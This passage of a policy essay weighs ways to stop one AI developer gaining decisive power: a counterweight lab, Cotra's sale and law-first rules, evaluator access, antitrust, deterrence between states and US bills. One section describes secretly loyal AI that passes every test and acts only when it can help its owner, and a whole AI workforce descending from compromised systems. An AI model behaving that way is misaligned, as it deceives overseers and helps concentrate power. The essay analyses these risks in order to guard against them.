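On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government to give safety talks a narrow exemption from competition law, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

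American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. Companies may make similar decisions independently, though, so the subscribers would have to show an agreement, not just a series of supportive posts. A slowdown that each lab adopts on its own is legally safer but much less reliable, because any lab can abandon it.

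The law also protects against the real danger that leading companies could use an agreement on the pace of progress to protect their own positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A limit that applied equally to everyone would help followers catch up, but one that required very expensive safety work might keep new labs out.

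Governments have offered some support but imposed few requirements. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Alberto reports that Trump had earlier refused to back a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

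Amodei also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If any lead can seem too small, democracies may never slow down.

However, Chinese labs might slow down as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American labs and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. A follower that depends on the leader is therefore less of an obstacle to a slowdown. A counterweight lab that could build frontier AI by itself would be a stronger check on the leader,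 but it could also more easily keep going when the leader paused.

### Safety time against concentrated power

Whether to add a lab depends on how much it changes the chances of a disaster and of a lasting seizure of power, and on how bad each would be. Suppose a lone leader has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and, if it avoids one, a 20 per cent chance of seizing lasting power. A close rival raises the first figure to 20 per cent and cuts the second to 5 per cent. The overall chance of a seizure of power then falls by 14 percentage points, from 18 to 4 per cent, while the chance of disaster rises by 10 points. On these invented numbers, the rival is worth adding only if lasting dictatorship is at least about 71 per cent as bad as the disaster.

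Takeoff speed affects both the danger of adding a lab and the need for one. If AI improves slowly, developers can find and correct most faults in weaker systems, so losing a month of testing does little harm. A counterweight lab is also less necessary, because ordinary competitors and governments have time to react.

Each month of testing matters more if AI progress speeds up. A leader can pause for no longer than its calendar lead, however fast AI is improving. At ten times today's pace, a three-month pause would have to cover as much progress as two and a half years bring now. The leader might use AI to speed up the checking, but only if it could already trust that AI. Faster progress increases the harm a rival can do, but it also strengthens the case for having one, because a lead becomes more dangerous in the wrong hands.

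A rival can't restrain the leader if the takeoff is too fast, though. In the lead-growth model, a lab that starts a few months behind may end up hopelessly behind in ability if progress accelerates enough. A counterweight lab would then have left less time for safety work in the years before the takeoff without limiting the leader's power during it. The case for adding a lab is therefore strongest if the takeoff is moderately fast, so that a lead could become decisive but a close rival could still keep up.

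## Other ways to stop one developer pulling far ahead

A counterweight lab restrains the leader by matching it. Laws, treaties and threats could instead limit what the leader builds, what it keeps to itself or how it uses its AI. If AI research speeds up suddenly, any such measure has to work within months. Each measure also needs an enforcer, who gains power that others may come to fear.

Governments could try to keep several companies level, but Cotra doubts this is the solution. Close competition leaves less time for safety work, and it is hard to keep rivals level with any precision. Cotra is more interested in two legal rules that would make the leading company less dangerous even if it stayed ahead.

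### Cotra's two rules

A sale rule would require each AI company to let anyone buy any model it uses internally. A private model helps a leader most when it does AI research. Under the sale rule, rivals could use the same model for their own research as soon as the leader did, instead of relying on tools several months old. The rule would therefore help most in a fast takeoff, when those months matter.

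The leader would keep its secret methods and its chips. Suppose it can run a million copies of its best model, keeps 600,000 for its own research and sells the rest in equal shares to 20 buyers. Each buyer then has 20,000 copies, which is much better than none but only a thirtieth of what the leader uses.

A company could also evade the rule by charging an absurd price or selling a weaker version. To prevent this, inspectors would need new legal powers to find out which models run on the company's own chips, check that customers get the same ones, and judge whether the price and supply are reasonable. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a review by a research institute that wants to prevent the early development of superintelligence, points out that without a duty to disclose, a government can't be sure what companies have built until they release it.

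The word "use" would also be hard to define. If testing a model counted as using it, companies would have to sell models before knowing whether they were safe. Otherwise, companies could describe much of their research as testing. Some tests are themselves dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Mythos but the public could not. The sale rule would have required Anthropic to either sell a very good hacking tool to anyone who wanted it or stop using it. Stopping would have slowed the leader, which people who fear racing might welcome. A softer rule could let a developer sell only to rivals, governments and other approved buyers, but somebody would have to choose them.

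Cotra's other proposal, a law-first rule, would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. This would limit what a developer could do with its lead without reducing the lead itself. An AI workforce trained to obey the law would refuse to help the head of a company seize power, as human employees can refuse now. The rule could work however fast the lead grew, as long as the company adopted it beforehand and each model passed the same training on to the successors it helped to build.

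Checking this would be harder than checking what a company sells. Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI to a human spy, and warn that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Such an AI might pass every test and act only when it had a real chance to help its owner. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor training, including who can change the data and code. Cotra wants internal controls that would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly change how the model is trained.

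The law also permits many ways of gaining power, such as lobbying and buying up suppliers. A ruler who controlled the legislature and the courts could make law-abiding AI obey them through the law. Most of the risk in nonplus's estimates comes from heads of government, so the law-first rule would protect a country better from a company than from its own leader.

### Access for governments and outside evaluators

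Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their frontier systems with several stakeholders. If only the president's staff could use the best model, they would gain the same advantage over everyone else that the company had. Legislators and judges would need access too, so that they could examine what the executive was doing with its AI. A company could grant this access in days, but it could withdraw it just as quickly unless the government held its own copy of the weights. Holding a copy would give the government more power and create another target for thieves.

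They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This only works if several providers have comparable models. A counterweight lab could be one of them, and government contracts would give it income that doesn't come from investors.

American officials currently depend on companies' cooperation. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

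Outside evaluators now have better access than most officials. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have access like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

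People inside a lab could notice a sudden lead long before it showed in a released model. The best example so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from that report, and METR can only publish what it finds, without the regulator that supports a bank examiner. METR also now works inside the two top-ranked developers, so a leak from this small non-profit could expose the secrets of both.

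The comparison with bank examiners would be closer if the law required evaluators. Schiff argues that it should, so that monitoring does not depend on which companies volunteer (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Under the voluntary September accord, internal and external auditors would assess safety (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

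### Competition law

Alexander trusted the government to break up a company that gained power slowly, but the government failed to break up Microsoft. It sued the company in May 1998 and in 2000 won an order to split it, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later and the case ended in a settlement. The government's case against Google's search business began in October 2020, and the court did not order remedies until September 2025. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows almost 100,000-fold in that time.

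Antitrust cases take years because a court has to define the market, study the company's past conduct and hear expert witnesses, and the loser can then appeal. Speeding up the courts would not be enough, because American law forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors but allows a company to win one with a better product. A developer that pulled ahead because its AI was good at research would have done nothing illegal, and if it kept its best model to itself, it might have no market share for a court to examine.

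Competition officials can act much faster on mergers, because companies must report large ones and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Officials could use this power to stop a leader from buying a counterweight lab, or two leading labs from combining. The merger that OpenAI's board proposed to Anthropic in 2023 would have joined the developers that now rank first and second.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to restructure the industry in advance. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not hold stakes in each other. Any company that used market dominance to suppress competitors could be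 ordered to split up.

This might hurt the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, less than the companies trying to catch them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own large data centres and would have to give up either those or their models. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs, though Amazon and Google would probably have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. A charter from Congress would also give politicians a way to punish a company that annoyed them.

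Splitting a leading lab could immediately produce two developers with equal models, because each half could keep a copy of the weights. This would create a counterweight without the need to raise tens of billions of dollars. The two halves would still have to divide the chips and staff, and the split would probably come too late unless Congress had already passed a law allowing it.

### One joint project or several

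Governments could also merge the leading labs into one project and control it together. The members would no longer race each other, so the project could use its lead to work on safety, and a counterweight lab inside the coalition would have no purpose.

Hadshar and Davidson considered a version of this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay for Forethought, and concluded that it would probably do more harm than good, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. They were unsure whether it would reduce racing, because China might respond by speeding up, or improve security, because the project would be a more attractive target for spies.

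The race model supports their doubts about racing. With µ at 2 and everyone's skill known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Merging them into two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1 would lower the chance to 42 per cent. Merging the labs would help much more if China joined, or if the two blocs trusted each other.

Other researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, as a model for a joint AI project. The United States owned 61 per cent of it when it began in 1964. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system, up to a limit of 40 per cent. The country with the best technology can therefore agree to share control, but this took nine years, and owning communications satellites did not give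 a member power over the others' armies.

Negotiations over atomic weapons went worse. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its bombs to an international authority once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto at the UN. Each side feared a period when the other would have an advantage. Governments would have the same problem with AI. They would need to agree on a joint project before anyone was far ahead, since they could not negotiate one during a fast takeoff.

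A joint project would also concentrate power more than any other measure considered here. Its members could reduce the danger by requiring several governments to approve major decisions and by giving each government a copy of the weights, so that the host country could not lock the others out. Without partners, the project would amount to nationalisation. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries that the executive branch would then control what AI systems value and who gets to use them.

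### Deterrence between states

Countries might restrain each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because data centres are fairly easy to damage.

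The threat is meant mainly to prevent what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", an advantage large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. An AI that could find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher might give a state that advantage. Rivals would also have reason to attack if they expected a state to lose control of its AI. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about how each side would escalate, more openness about what data centres are doing, and building them far from cities.

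Deterrence could fail in a fast takeoff because rivals might not notice a bid for domination in time. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better algorithm running in an existing one. It is also unclear when ordinary progress becomes a bid for domination, so a nervous government might attack too early, and attacking a nuclear power could start a war.

The history is not very encouraging either. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two cases to show how far fear can push people: Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built large nuclear arsenals. Sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 delayed the Iranian programme without ending it.

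A delay may be enough in AI, however. If a leader is three months ahead, an attack that delays it by three months removes the lead. Deterrence might work better against a narrow lead than it did against the bomb, provided the leader's AI could not already stop the attack.

MAIM would do little to stop a company from dominating its own country, since the threat of sabotage comes from foreign governments. It would also leave control of AI with the few states able to sabotage others and survive retaliation. A counterweight lab in a smaller country could become a target as it approached the frontier.

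### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made several proposals to let the government inspect or stop AI models.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a company needs for release |
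| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a government licence | Suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies, which report incidents | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Make release depend on its recommendations |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It is the only one that would have the government test models directly, and the tests would come before both internal use and release. These tests could reveal a lead a company was hiding.

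Most of these proposals concern accidents and misuse more than concentrated power. A model could pass every safety test and still give its owner a dangerous lead. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this because it would let the federal AI testing centre require companies to limit the growth of their models' abilities or the resources they use. The centre could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. But a limit on the rate of growth, unlike a shared ceiling, would leave the leader ahead.

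Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and at today's pace effective compute would grow about 32-fold in that time. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The FRONTIER Act set a similar standard when its sponsors introduced it in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A lead that grows quietly may not meet either standard until it is too late to act. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have tools to act earlier.

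Other proposals have gaps that a leader could use. The American AI Security Act lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, so an agency with too few experts could approve models by default. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a company that kept its best model to itself would be exempt. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day. That is less than a quarter of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026, and too little to stop a company that expected to dominate the world.

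A counterweight lab might also be exempt from independent audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that annual audits apply to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A non-profit funded by donations with almost no sales could build a frontier model without meeting the revenue test, although it would still have to report on its models and any incidents.

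Officials can enforce a limit on automated research only if they know how much of it is happening. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports, and that the government go to court to halt development or internal use. Requiring a court order would make it harder for a president to use the power against a company that had offended them, or to spare a friendly one. The SAFE AI Act gives the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints, the power to block a release. A court order might take longer than a decision by the secretary, though judges can issue temporary orders within days.

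Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump could veto any of these bills. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that the state could act sooner, and that limits on self-improving AI need to be in place within nine months. The governor has recommended powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap the compute a company uses for AI research done by AI. The recommendations are not yet law, and companies could challenge them in court, but Wiblin points out that they could hardly move all their researchers out of California in a few months.

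The effect of such a cap would depend heavily on whether it was a fixed amount or a share of each company's compute. If a leader had ten units of compute and a follower had one, a limit of one unit each would remove the leader's advantage in automated research. A limit of 10 per cent of each company's compute would slow both but leave the leader with ten times as much compute for that research.

### What a counterweight lab would still need

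A joint project that included every leading developer would remove the need for a counterweight lab. The sale rule and an equal limit on all developers would together remove most of that need, because rivals could buy the leader's best model and would have time to catch up. The two measures would also cost far less than a new frontier lab. Even an 18-month delay would be shorter than the roughly two years xAI took to reach the frontier with Musk's funding.

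If governments adopted only weaker measures, a counterweight lab would still depend on several of them. It would need merger control to keep the leader from buying it, and probably the sale rule to give it up-to-date research tools during a takeoff. Government purchases from several suppliers would help fund it. The law-first rule and embedded evaluators would have to cover the lab as well as its rivals, in case it overtook them.

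The lab would be most valuable where government fails, for example because officials depend on the leading company or are allied with it. But those officials could also cut off the lab's chips or take it over. Only a lab with support and computing power in several countries, like the network Bengio proposed, would have much protection against this.
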